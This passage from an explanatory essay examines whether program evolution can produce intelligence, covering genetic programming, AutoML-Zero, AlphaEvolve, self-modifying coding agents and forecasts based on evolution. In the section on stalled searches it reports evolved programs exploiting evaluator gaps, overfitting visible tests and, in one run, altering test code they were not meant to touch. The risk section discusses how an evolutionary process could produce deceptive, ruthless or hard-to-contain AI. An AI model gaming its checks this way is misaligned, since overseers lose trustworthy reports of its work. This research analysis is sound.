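The computer scientist John Koza established this approach, called genetic programming, in the 1990s. In its usual form, every program is a tree of operations. The formula *x* × (*x* + 1), for example, has a multiplication at the top, with *x* on one branch and *x* + 1 on the other. The computer scores a population of random trees, copies the better ones, and makes new programs by altering a tree or swapping branches between two parents. Swapping the *x* + 1 in this formula with the *x* in 3 − *x* gives *x*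 × *x* and 3 − (*x* + 1). Both are valid formulas, so the swap can't produce a program that fails to run. But a branch that was useful in one program is often useless in another.

By 2010 Koza had reported a series of results that he called human-competitive. One unusually long run took 28.8 days on a machine with 1,000 nodes and produced two patentable inventions. The results became more numerous and more intricate as computers became faster, and Koza expected this to continue.

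In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) judged the same record much less favorably. He thought most of the progress came from searching more of the possible programs with more computing power, which would improve random search too. More computing power helps almost any search, so the trend can't settle this disagreement. A fair test would give evolution and random search the same number of attempts.

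### Yampolskiy's one-hour test

Yampolskiy wanted to know whether anyone had evolved non-trivial software from scratch and without human help. He called a program non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. The program could use existing software libraries, but the search could not start from an earlier version of it.

He searched surveys of the field and its best-known results and found nothing that passed. The human-competitive results were optimized solutions to particular problems, not new software. He also cited a critique by Woodward and Bai, who found that few papers on genetic programming described evolved programs that could repeat steps and use memory. The evolved programs they reviewed had at most two nested loops.

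One of his examples is AI Programmer, a 2017 system that took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" followed by random characters. A program that printed "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations.

The second text has 15 more characters than the first and took about 1,060 times as many generations. Blindly guessing 15 more letters would have multiplied the work by more than 10^20, so selection must have been building on partial successes. Yampolskiy's suggestion that "Brute Forcing Strings" would have been a better title for this work is therefore a little unfair. Selection could build on partial successes because the researchers already had the text they wanted and could compare each program's output with it, but nobody has a similar target for general intelligence.

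Yampolskiy weighs six explanations for the failure. He thinks it is very unlikely that thousands of researchers all programmed the method incorrectly. He says that if their algorithms leave out some important part of evolution, critics should write better ones. He also doubts that the environments are too simple, because computer viruses already spread across the internet and virtual worlds such as Second Life are more complex than the early Earth was.

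His reply about environments is weak. A complicated world helps only if programs must deal with it to reproduce. Putting a program in Second Life makes no difference if the computer scores it only for printing "hi". In Avida, changing only which functions earned a reward determined whether the hardest one evolved.

The remaining explanations are too little computing power, a space of programs in which small improvements can't lead to useful ones, and an error in Darwin's theory. Yampolskiy favors the first, pointing out that neural networks also performed poorly for decades, until researchers had more data and faster computers. In his conclusion, however, he attributes the problem to the very large, discrete space of working programs. That is a different explanation, because faster computers would do little for a population that has no series of small improvements to follow. Discreteness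 can't be the whole problem, since DNA is also discrete.

### Why the failure is not evidence against Darwin

Yampolskiy imagines what a modern Darwin might have predicted, for instance that simulated evolution would produce results about as complex as nature's, and marks these predictions as false. He would consider an error in Darwin's theory only after ruling out everything else. But these predictions don't follow from the theory. It does not imply that in every programming language, complicated programs can be reached by steps that each improve the program, or that a few weeks on a computer should be enough to reach one.

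A small search for useful programs would probably fail whether or not natural selection produced animals, so its failure isn't evidence either way. The evidence for natural selection comes from fossils, genomes and living populations, such as Lenski's bacteria, which continue to adapt. It doesn't depend on the results of genetic programming.

Yampolskiy also argues that if software can't evolve gradually, the accepted explanation of the origin of species must be wrong, because animals solve the problems of their environments much as programs solve ours. This doesn't follow, because two systems can face similar problems and still have very different fitness landscapes, depending on what a single mutation can change.

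### Evolving a learning algorithm

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) made the comparison with random search that Koza's results lacked. The Google team evolved programs that learn from examples, a task more relevant to intelligence than printing text.

Each program has three parts, which set up the memory, make a prediction, and change the memory after the program sees the correct answer. The researchers provided 65 mathematical operations that students typically learn by high school, such as multiplying a number by a vector, and left out derivatives and all concepts from machine learning. In the main experiments, every program started empty. The computer repeatedly picked about ten programs at random, copied the best with a random mutation, and deleted the oldest program in the population. A mutation could add or remove an instruction, change one of its inputs, or replace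 a whole part with random instructions.

Even on the easiest tasks, which involved fitting a linear relationship, only about one in ten million random programs beat a standard method. Evolution found such programs five times as efficiently as random search, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder. When the relationship was nonlinear, random search found nothing, but evolution found a 14-instruction program for a small neural network, including backpropagation, which works backward from the network's error to calculate how to adjust its earlier layers.

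The researchers made the search in this experiment easier by allowing only the operations that such a network needs, fixing the length of each part of the program to match a known solution, and generating the training data from networks of the same design. Programs scored on only one task memorized that network's parameters, but a way to learn them evolved when the researchers scored programs on many tasks with different parameters, up to 100 in one experiment. This supports the idea that varied environments favor learning over fixed behavior.

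The researchers removed most of these restrictions in a larger search. They allowed 58 operations for predicting and learning, and the programs had to tell two kinds of small picture apart. The search ran on 10,000 processor cores, each able to test thousands of programs a second. If it lasted the usual five days, it tested roughly 10^13 programs. The table compares the best evolved program with two standard methods on new pictures.

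| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.65% |
| Two-layer neural network | 82.22% |
| Best evolved program | 84.06% |

The evolved program used gradient descent, added noise to its input, multiplied two noisy copies of the input together, and combined the parameters from every stage of training. Researchers had already invented versions of all these techniques, but nobody had built them into the search.

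Real and colleagues still supplied a lot. They decided that a program should have separate parts for predicting and learning, wrote the loop that fed it examples, and provided labeled pictures. The language had an operation that could multiply an entire matrix, but it had no loops or reusable functions, so evolution had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. Before the final test, they also tuned the best program's numerical constants, and gave the two standard methods the same amount of computation for tuning.

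Whether the 14-instruction network passes Yampolskiy's test depends on what the programmer knows. A programmer who knows backpropagation could write it in a few minutes, but inventing backpropagation would take much more than an hour. The network is still the best evidence here that unguided program evolution can discover something important, although only in a small search space that people had prepared.

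The larger search also used very little computation by current standards. If each core did 10^10 operations per second, the search used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of the amount used to train Grok 4.

### Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, made perhaps the strongest research case for taking a route like evolution's. Jeff Clune, who also worked on POET, proposed building an AI-generating algorithm, a system that starts with very little and learns to produce general AI. It would need to automate three things:

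- the architecture of the learner, meaning how its parts connect;
- the learning algorithm, which AutoML-Zero later evolved in a simple form;
- the environments that the learner trains in, which POET had begun to generate.

Clune thought that the environments would be the hardest to automate. In the alternative, which he called the manual approach, researchers would invent every building block of intelligence and then combine them. He listed dozens of possible blocks, from memory to planning, and noted that a block may work well with some others but not all. Combining them might take a project on the scale of the Apollo program.

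Clune's main evidence was the history of machine learning. Researchers in computer vision first tried to program vision by hand. Later they designed the visual features and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012, they had enough data and computing power for networks to learn the features as well, and these networks did better. Clune expected learned algorithms and architectures to replace hand-designed ones in the same way. He thought an AI-generating algorithm would probably be the first to reach general AI, though he was very uncertain.

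Clune also wrote that this is "the only approach that we are certain can work", because evolution has already produced general intelligence. He acknowledged that evolution took "unfathomable amounts of computation" and that researchers would have to find shortcuts. But one success on Earth doesn't show that the process would work again, or that a version with shortcuts would keep whatever made it work.

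Clune explains why selecting directly for intelligence, an obvious shortcut, could fail, using an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. If you gave bacteria IQ tests to breed from the best performers, they would all get the same score, so you would have no basis for selection. A test can also reward changes that lead away from the goal. For these reasons, Clune wanted the algorithm to generate its own series of problems.

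His proposal also doesn't depend on mutation and selection. He notes that many other methods could replace evolution, including gradient-based ones. An AI-generating algorithm could therefore succeed without showing that blind variation can produce intelligence.

### Language models as a source of mutations

A random mutation is just as likely to damage the best line in a program as the worst. A language model trained on code can infer what the program is for and rewrite the part that seems weakest. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits an earlier project, Evolution through Large Models, with using language models as "intelligent mutation operators". Google DeepMind's FunSearch then used the idea to make mathematical discoveries.

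DeepMind's AlphaEvolve greatly extended it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. The system takes a program from its database, along with other programs that did well.
2. It shows them to a Gemini language model with their scores, a description of the problem and any background material that people have provided.
3. The model writes a change to the program.
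4. An evaluator written by people runs the new program and scores it, and promising programs go into the database.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best method of its kind had needed 49. AlphaEvolve started with a standard optimization program and, in 15 mutations, evolved it into the search program that found the new method.

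It also worked on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, matching the best known answer on about 75% of them and improving on it in about 20%. A scheduling rule it evolved for Google's data centers recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another program made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

These programs easily pass the one-hour test for difficulty, but they don't meet the condition that the search start from scratch, because people wrote the initial programs and the evaluators. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised on how to state them. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using the system spent months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions.

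### Agents that rewrite their own code

While AlphaEvolve improves programs that other people want to use, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar search to the program that makes the changes. The search starts with a simple coding agent, which is a language model plus code that lets it read files, run commands and edit programs. The agent examines its failures on a set of programming tasks, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new agent and keeps it in an archive if it can still edit code. High-scoring agents with few descendants are the most likely to become the next parents.

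After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On a second benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added better tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun to try a task several times and choose the best attempt.

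The changes also helped with a different language model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the version the search had used, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. Two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their parents, but the archive had kept them.

The language model itself never changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model limits what the system can do, and that people still wrote the rules for choosing parents. Later systems have relaxed some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. A system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

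Other successors train the language model during the search. In *From Search to Signal*, Yuan, Zhou and Tang (2026) rewarded a model for writing programs that the search kept and was likely to use again as parents. Their method had the best average result on three of four planning and packing problems, but its advantage over one existing kind of reward was too small to be sure of on any of the four.

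The searches have also become cheaper. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a free system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports that a $28 search broke ten records for fitting circles into a shape. The search used one model call per round and kept no database of programs.

The number of candidates has fallen dramatically since AutoML-Zero.

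| System | Source of changes | What evolved | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Random mutation | Short learning algorithms | About 10^13 |
| FunSearch | Small language models | One function of 10 to 20 lines | Millions |
| AlphaEvolve | Large language models | Up to hundreds of lines | Thousands |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Large language model | A coding agent | 80 |

The tasks differ, so the table is not a controlled comparison. A language model also uses far more computation to write one candidate program than AutoML-Zero used to mutate one, even excluding the model's training.

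### These searches also stall

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four evolutionary coding agents on 16 tasks, with 100 rounds per run. A typical run made a few large gains and then stopped improving, a pattern they call "jackpot-then-flat". On competitive programming problems, the typical run found its best program about halfway through. The best program was usually only four to six generations removed from the starting one, so most of the search went into branches that did not produce it.

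The models also wasted effort on repetition, much as random mutation does. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

A further experiment compared the later part of the search with a method that hardly used a language model. The researchers took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems, asked a model to identify the adjustable numbers in each, and used an ordinary optimization method to try 24 settings of those numbers. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program from the whole run. On these problems, the later rounds seem to have been mostly an inefficient way to adjust numbers. But the optimizer needed a good starting program, which the language model had written.

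High scores can also be misleading. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programming solutions on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, improving on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports programs that exploited gaps in the evaluator, and one long run that began to alter testing code it was not supposed to change. The paper calls this kind of evolution "a local refiner" that does not find very different designs by itself.

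Designers now plan for searches that stall. When *ExpEvolve* (2026) detects a plateau, it explores more randomly until the score improves. The system in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) starts again and asks the model for a substantially different algorithm. Runs of 100 rounds can't show whether a much longer search would eventually escape a plateau without such help.

### Does selection still matter?

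Novikov and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve needs evolution, or whether its language model could write equally good programs if asked often enough. They gave the model the same starting program every time instead of its best results so far, and AlphaEvolve did clearly worse on both problems they tried. The Darwin Gödel Machine also did worse without its archive. Its progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes, so that improved agents could not modify their successors.

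*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compared evolution with prompting alone on software that divides a mobile network's capacity between users. Each search could make 64 proposals with the same model. Prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts, while evolution kept improving.

Other comparisons are less favorable to evolution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that simple methods performed comparably to code evolution. These methods included asking the model to solve the problem from scratch many times, as *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found that the best balance between starting new searches and continuing old ones depends on the task, the method and the budget. On one task, the method that looked worst with one starting point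 was the best with forty.

Many published systems have not been compared with a random search given an equal budget. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-improving systems for recommending and ranking items, none of which had been tested this way. Selection helps on some problems, but a high score alone doesn't show how much of an evolutionary system's improvement came from selection.

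Even so, selection and testing must contribute something. AlphaEvolve's programmers did not know its 48-step multiplication method at the start, and no one had published it, so the model could not have copied it from its training data. The evaluator rejected bad proposals, and the database let the model build on good ones.

### Is this evidence for unguided evolution?

Most of the knowledge behind the changes came from people. Language models learned to program from code that people wrote and their explanations of what it does and why. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve uses the model's "world knowledge" to mutate programs, and found that it worked better with stronger models. When Pelleriti and colleagues gave models the same prompts that had led to 36 breakthroughs, the new programs were almost never identical to the originals but typically recovered about 76% of the score. With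 a good prompt, a model can apparently reproduce much of a breakthrough.

A supporter of unguided evolution could reply that the model only makes the search faster. AlphaEvolve's 15 mutations show that a path of improvements leads from an ordinary program to a new discovery, and random mutation could find the same path given enough time.

This reply leaves out how much one mutation can change. A fitness landscape depends on which mutations are possible, so it changes with the source of mutations. A language model can replace ten lines at once with ten new ones that work together. If each line had 1,000 plausible versions, random changes would have to find one combination in 10^30, unless some of the new lines were useful without the others. Random mutation may therefore be unable to reach programs that a language model can reach in a few steps.

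Organisms on Earth evolved a representation that makes useful changes more likely, and unguided programs might too. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine don't show that they would, because their language models had already learned from people's code which changes tend to be useful.

A direct test would replace the language model with random mutations in the same search, and keep the starting program, evaluator and total computation the same. AlphaEvolve's published comparisons removed the larger model or the evolutionary database, but always kept some language model. For a fair comparison, the total would have to include the computation used to train the model, which would allow an enormous number of random changes. If random mutation still failed, that would show that extra searching could not easily replace the model's knowledge. If it succeeded, that would be much better evidence for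 unguided evolution than anything a language model has found.

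## What AI built by training shows about the difficulty

According to the argument from problem difficulty, engineers can build intelligent machines by whatever method works. They have now built machines with very broad abilities by training neural networks, without repeating evolution. This supports the argument's conclusion, but it is much weaker evidence that programs could evolve intelligence.

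### What trained systems can do

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem and steered the work toward a version that might let him combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a key suggestion near the end.

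The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that it filled more than 250,000 pages. Two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Within a week, Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*.

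Four months earlier, an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture by finding a counterexample, which mathematicians had verified by the next morning. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) dates this algebra problem to 1939. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

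The same kind of model also does ordinary work. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that useful AI agents were about a decade away. By March 2026 he had almost stopped writing code by hand, leaving most of it to agents, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026) ("Only 5,000 People Have Seen AI's Real Abilities").

Today's systems can handle most intellectual subjects, but not yet everything that general intelligence covers. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". They are also much weaker at physical tasks. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed only next year.

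Training them took far less computation than evolution did. Parekh puts it at 1.8 × 10^19 calculations for OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018 and nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, an increase of about fifty million times. backslashN notes that Anthropic's limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models includes training after the first stage. A reply to that post points out that the most capable Claude models may be exceptions. Even if one of them used 10^28 FLOP, that would be a ten-trillionth of Cotra's evolution anchor, an estimate of 10^41 FLOP.

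### Why gradient descent learns more from each trial

Much of this saving comes from the training method. In the earlier task, a program has to turn 1, 2 and 3 into 5, 8 and 11 by multiplying by *a* and adding *b*. The candidate (4, 1) gives 5, 9 and 13, which are too high by 0, 1 and 2. Selection keeps or discards the candidate based only on its total error, which doesn't show which of *a* and *b* to change.

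Gradient descent calculates how the error would change if each number changed slightly. It is easiest to use squared errors, which add up to 0 + 1 + 4 = 5. The slopes are:

- for *a*: 2 × (0 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 3) = 16
- for *b*: 2 × (0 + 1 + 2) = 6

Both slopes are positive, so both numbers should go down, and *a* should go down more because its slope is larger. Subtracting 0.03 times each slope gives (3.52, 0.82), and the error falls from 5 to 0.6. The slope for *b* is now negative, so the next step lowers *a* and raises *b*, toward the perfect program (3, 2).

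The advantage grows with the number of parameters. In a neural network of any size, finding the slopes by backpropagation takes about twice as much computation as running the network forward, so one trial with slopes takes about as much computation as three without them. Meta's language model Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters. Finding its slopes by changing one parameter at a time would take 70 billion trials, or about 23 billion times as much computation as one trial with backpropagation.

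Changing every parameter at once doesn't help selection much. In a network with *n* parameters, a small random change typically has only about 1/√*n* of the effect on the error that a gradient step of the same size has. For 70 billion parameters that is about 1/265,000, and half the time the error goes up. Most of the change is in useless directions, which does harm unless the change is very small. The number of trials therefore again grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

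We can also compare selection and gradient descent by how many bits of information they provide. Keeping the better of two candidates provides at most one bit. Each step of gradient descent on a model with 70 billion parameters provides a direction for every parameter, though these directions are not independent, because they all come from the same small batch of text. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a conversation with Karpathy, Patel estimated that Llama 3 70B stores about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) it trained on. That is about a trillion bits, so selection between pairs would need at least a trillion comparisons to provide as much.

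Gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly with the parameters, and a formula connecting the two. Engineers design neural networks to meet these conditions. No formula connects an animal's genes to its number of offspring, and the behavior of most computer programs doesn't change smoothly as their code changes.

Much of the advantage also disappears in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training makes successful attempts more likely. Karpathy described this as "sucking supervision through a straw" because a long attempt may receive only a single number at the end. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit, as survival does, although training still uses that bit to adjust every parameter.

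In an early project at OpenAI, Karpathy tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but random clicking earned rewards too rarely for the agent to learn. Avida's populations failed in the same way when only the hardest function earned a reward. Agents can now learn such tasks because they start from a language model, which succeeds often enough to earn rewards they can learn from.

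### Did engineers take evolution's place?

Before any of these results, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that evolution is the wrong model for how people would build general AI. He objected to a picture in which an automated search produces the AI, the search does most of the design work, and the finished AI then thinks and learns without the search. He thought that two of these might be true together, but probably not all three.

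Byrnes preferred to compare the human genome to the source code of a learning program. Training the program then corresponds to a person's learning over a lifetime, and engineers take the place of evolution. Other researchers compare training to evolution.

| In biology | Byrnes's comparison | Training as evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Engineers writing code | The main stage of training |
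| The genome | Source code | The trained parameters |
| Learning in a lifetime | Training | Learning within a conversation |

One of Byrnes's reasons is that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm themselves. Automated search is good at producing programs that run quickly and contain a huge amount of detail, such as what trucks look like from every angle. A learning algorithm, by contrast, takes a lot of computation to run but relies on a few general principles that people can work out. AutoML-Zero had already evolved a form of backpropagation, but in a small search space that people had prepared.

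Another reason is that a single trial could take months if each candidate has to learn about the world before it can be judged. One comparison a month would provide at most 120 bits of information in ten years. Running a thousand candidates at once and keeping the best would raise this only to about ten bits a month. Byrnes thought a search this slow could adjust a few settings in an algorithm that people had designed, but could not design a new one.

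Byrnes said the weakest point in this argument was that a search might produce an AI that already knows a lot and can also keep learning by itself. GPT-3 partly fit that description. Byrnes doubted that training would make such models much better at learning by themselves, because a model that already knows what is in a textbook has little need to learn from it. Engineers would also have to solve the learning problem twice, once in their own code and once inside the network.

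Training has gone further than Byrnes expected. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that trained models are very good at learning from material in a long conversation. Nobody wrote the procedure they use to do this. Karpathy thinks it arises because the internet contains a huge number of patterns for a model to continue. Limited memory probably helps too, because a network with room for only 0.07 bits per token can't memorize most of its training text, so it benefits from recognizing new patterns as they appear. Byrnes had suggested that the small size of the genome forces human brains to learn in much the same way.

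Karpathy calls the main stage of training "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to reach a starting point that evolution reached by other means. In a blog post that MarketNews reproduced, he wrote that networks with billions of parameters need a signal rich in information, and that "We are not going to re-run evolution." Patel objected that evolution mostly provides a way of learning, while training also provides knowledge. Llama 3 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, 200 times as much as the human genome, which supports Patel's objection.

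Sutskever said that training is meant to play the role of both evolution and childhood, but that evolution might have an advantage. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Evolution may have built in a general sense of how well things are going, which a model might or might not acquire from text. But Sutskever doubted that inherited knowledge explains why people learn mathematics and programming so well, because these skills are too recent to have evolved. He inferred that people have a better method of learning than models do. Amodei places training between evolution and human learning, since models start with random parameters and need trillions of tokens.

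Both comparisons are partly right. As Byrnes expected, people designed the network, the training method and the goal. Gradient descent then produced much of the rest of the design, including parts that nobody fully understands. That makes training more like evolution than Byrnes thought likely, although training, unlike evolution, involves no blind mutation.

### The dispute over biological forecasts

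The same results bear on whether Cotra was right to forecast AI from biological quantities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that AI would use computation differently from brains or evolution, so the amount either of them used would reveal little about how much AI needed. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but that was no reason to predict that AI would arrive when computers could first draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky also criticized Moravec, who in 1988 had used an estimate of the brain's speed to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

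Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Cotra's employer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He valued the estimates mainly as bounds. If repeating evolution would be enough, 10^41 FLOP is roughly the most that engineers should need, even if they use another method.

The evolution anchor was far too high an estimate of the computation AI would take, as Yudkowsky expected. Cotra's lowest anchor, the computation a brain does in 30 years, was closer. At 10^15 FLOP/s for about 10^9 seconds, that comes to 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-6 Astra used. This isn't very impressive, because Cotra's anchors ranged from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, and any result in that range would have been fairly close to one of them.

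Karnofsky's use of the figure as a bound has held up better. Suppose someone in 2020 knew only that general AI would take more than the 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 and less than 10^41 FLOP. Spreading the probability evenly over those 17.5 orders of magnitude would have given a 20% chance that 10^27 FLOP would be enough. With an upper bound of 10^60, the chance would still have been about 10%. So even a very loose bound could have been a reason to take early success seriously. But Yudkowsky's objection also applies to the even spread, because nothing about evolution implies that each order of magnitude is equally likely.

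Cotra's combined forecast from all six anchors gave a median of about 2050 for AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. That now looks late to many researchers. In the November 2026 debate that Patel hosted, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. These are different milestones and none has been reached, so Cotra's forecast could still be roughly right.

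In their disagreement in the 1970s, Moravec was right that machines needed vastly more computing power, and McCarthy was right that they also needed new ideas. Sutskever points out that researchers used at most 64 graphics chips for any experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They could test the idea with very little computing power, but turning it into a system that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis took far more.

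### Do these systems inherit evolution's work?

Another objection is that language models learn from what people have written. Evolution produced those people, and their cultures developed the knowledge in their writing over thousands of years. The 10^27 FLOP used to train GPT-6 Astra includes none of that work. Karpathy makes a similar point when he says that researchers who train models by imitation are building "ghosts" rather than animals.

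Llama 3 70B can store about a trillion bits inherited from its training text, almost 3,000 times the 392 million bits in the part of the human genome that is clearly under selection. Much of it consists of facts that no genome contains, such as the dates of battles, but it also includes examples of people planning, arguing and correcting mistakes.

The text also had to be varied. Amodei recalls that GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of literary writing, did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the internet, began to generalize. Text therefore provided some of the variety that organisms got from a rich environment.

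This doesn't weaken the conclusion that engineers can build broadly capable machines, because they have the text. Byrnes uses the existence of that text to explain why AI could arrive much faster than human intelligence did. Early humans had little reason to share ideas if nobody listened, or to listen if nobody shared. Programmers can skip that stage because a culture full of ideas already exists.

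The models also do more than repeat what they read. No one had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Reinforcement learning can reward any answer that passes a check, so a model can find solutions that no person has written down. But this has worked for general tasks only after a model has learned from human text. AlphaGo's successor learned without human games, but it learned only a board game.

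The objection is stronger against the claim that intelligence is easy to find from scratch, because copying intelligence from human text doesn't show that it is easy to invent. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton and Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us". If such an agent acquired general abilities without any human text, the objection would be much weaker.

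### Would selection have found the same networks?

Trained AI is better evidence than human evolution in one respect, because we were not bound to observe a success. We could easily have existed in a world where training neural networks failed. The success of training is therefore evidence that workable designs for broad intelligence are not extremely rare, at least when there is human text to train on. This is one part of what Shulman and Bostrom call Non-hard Intelligence.

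Training provides little evidence for the other part, a smooth path of small improvements from simple nervous systems to human brains. A transformer starts with billions of parameters, in an arrangement people chose because it learns well. Evolution had to reach each brain through ancestors that could survive and reproduce.

Training Llama 3 70B would have taken roughly 23 billion times as much computation if each calculation of the slopes had been replaced with a separate trial for every parameter. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the model needed about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Without slopes, it would have needed about 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP. That is over a hundred million times what GPT-6 Astra used, but only about a millionth of the evolution anchor.

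Even this imaginary search would have a lot of help. People would still supply the network, and they would score each candidate by how well it predicts trillions of words of human writing. The error would also change smoothly, so almost any candidate could improve a little. Unguided program evolution has none of these advantages, and it could fail even with 10^41 FLOP if small mutations don't lead from simple programs to intelligent ones.

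## What the argument implies for risk from self-improving AI

Evolution also appears in arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. Some writers worry that people might evolve a dangerous program. Others think the history of evolution shows that AI could improve itself very quickly, that training can produce AI with goals nobody intended, or that AI systems will begin to evolve by themselves. Only the worry about evolving a dangerous program relies heavily on the claim that programs could evolve general intelligence.

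### Could unguided evolution produce dangerous AI?

Blind mutation and selection could produce a dangerous general intelligence only if small mutations could lead from simple programs to intelligent ones, in an environment that rewarded the steps between them. The search would have to fit within the computing power someone could afford. It would also have to succeed before other methods did, or produce something that people with advanced AI of their own could not contain. Nothing in the experiments so far suggests that this is close. Complexity stopped growing in Avida and Genesis, and the systems that now evolve useful software rely on language models for their mutations.

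Clune nevertheless took the danger seriously when he proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would start with very little and learn to produce general AI. Such an algorithm is meant to start a runaway process that ends in something more intelligent than people. Clune thought the process might begin abruptly, because an amount of computation that had never achieved much could be enough once somebody combined the right components. A scientist might start an experiment, go to sleep, and wake up to find that it had created sentient life. Clune considered this unlikely any time soon and expected to see signs of progress first, but he warned that the first person to succeed might not realize it until afterwards.

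In Hash Chemistry, a slightly larger grid set off runaway growth. This gives some reason to expect abrupt changes, although the patterns grew only in size, not in ability.

Clune was also concerned about the values such a process might give an AI. A researcher might copy the ruthless competition found in nature because it seems to work faster. The resulting AI could be violent, jealous or deceptive because those traits helped it win in its simulated world. A researcher could also produce such an AI by accident, without noticing what the rules of that world reward. People would probably understand the AI less well than a system they had built piece by piece, though Clune admitted that ordinary neural networks are already so hard to understand that this may make little difference.

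Another concern is that the programs themselves could suffer. Evolution on Earth involved a huge amount of animal suffering, and Clune asked whether it would be ethical to run an algorithm that repeats it. If simulated nervous systems can suffer, the amount of suffering could be enormous, because Cotra's estimate assumes that 10^21 worm-like animals are alive at any time.

Clune published the proposal anyway. He expected society to pursue this route if it turned out to be the fastest, and thought people would be better prepared if they knew the risks. Most of these concerns apply even without blind mutation. An AI-generating algorithm that used gradient descent would still be hard to understand and could still reward ruthlessness.

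Harm also doesn't require general intelligence. *Robot Evolution* (2021) argues that physical robots with the intelligence of animals could be dangerous because of their bodies, especially if they cooperated in large numbers as ants and wasps do. A population that stopped improving at that level would not reach general intelligence, but it could still do damage.

### Does evolution's history predict fast self-improvement?

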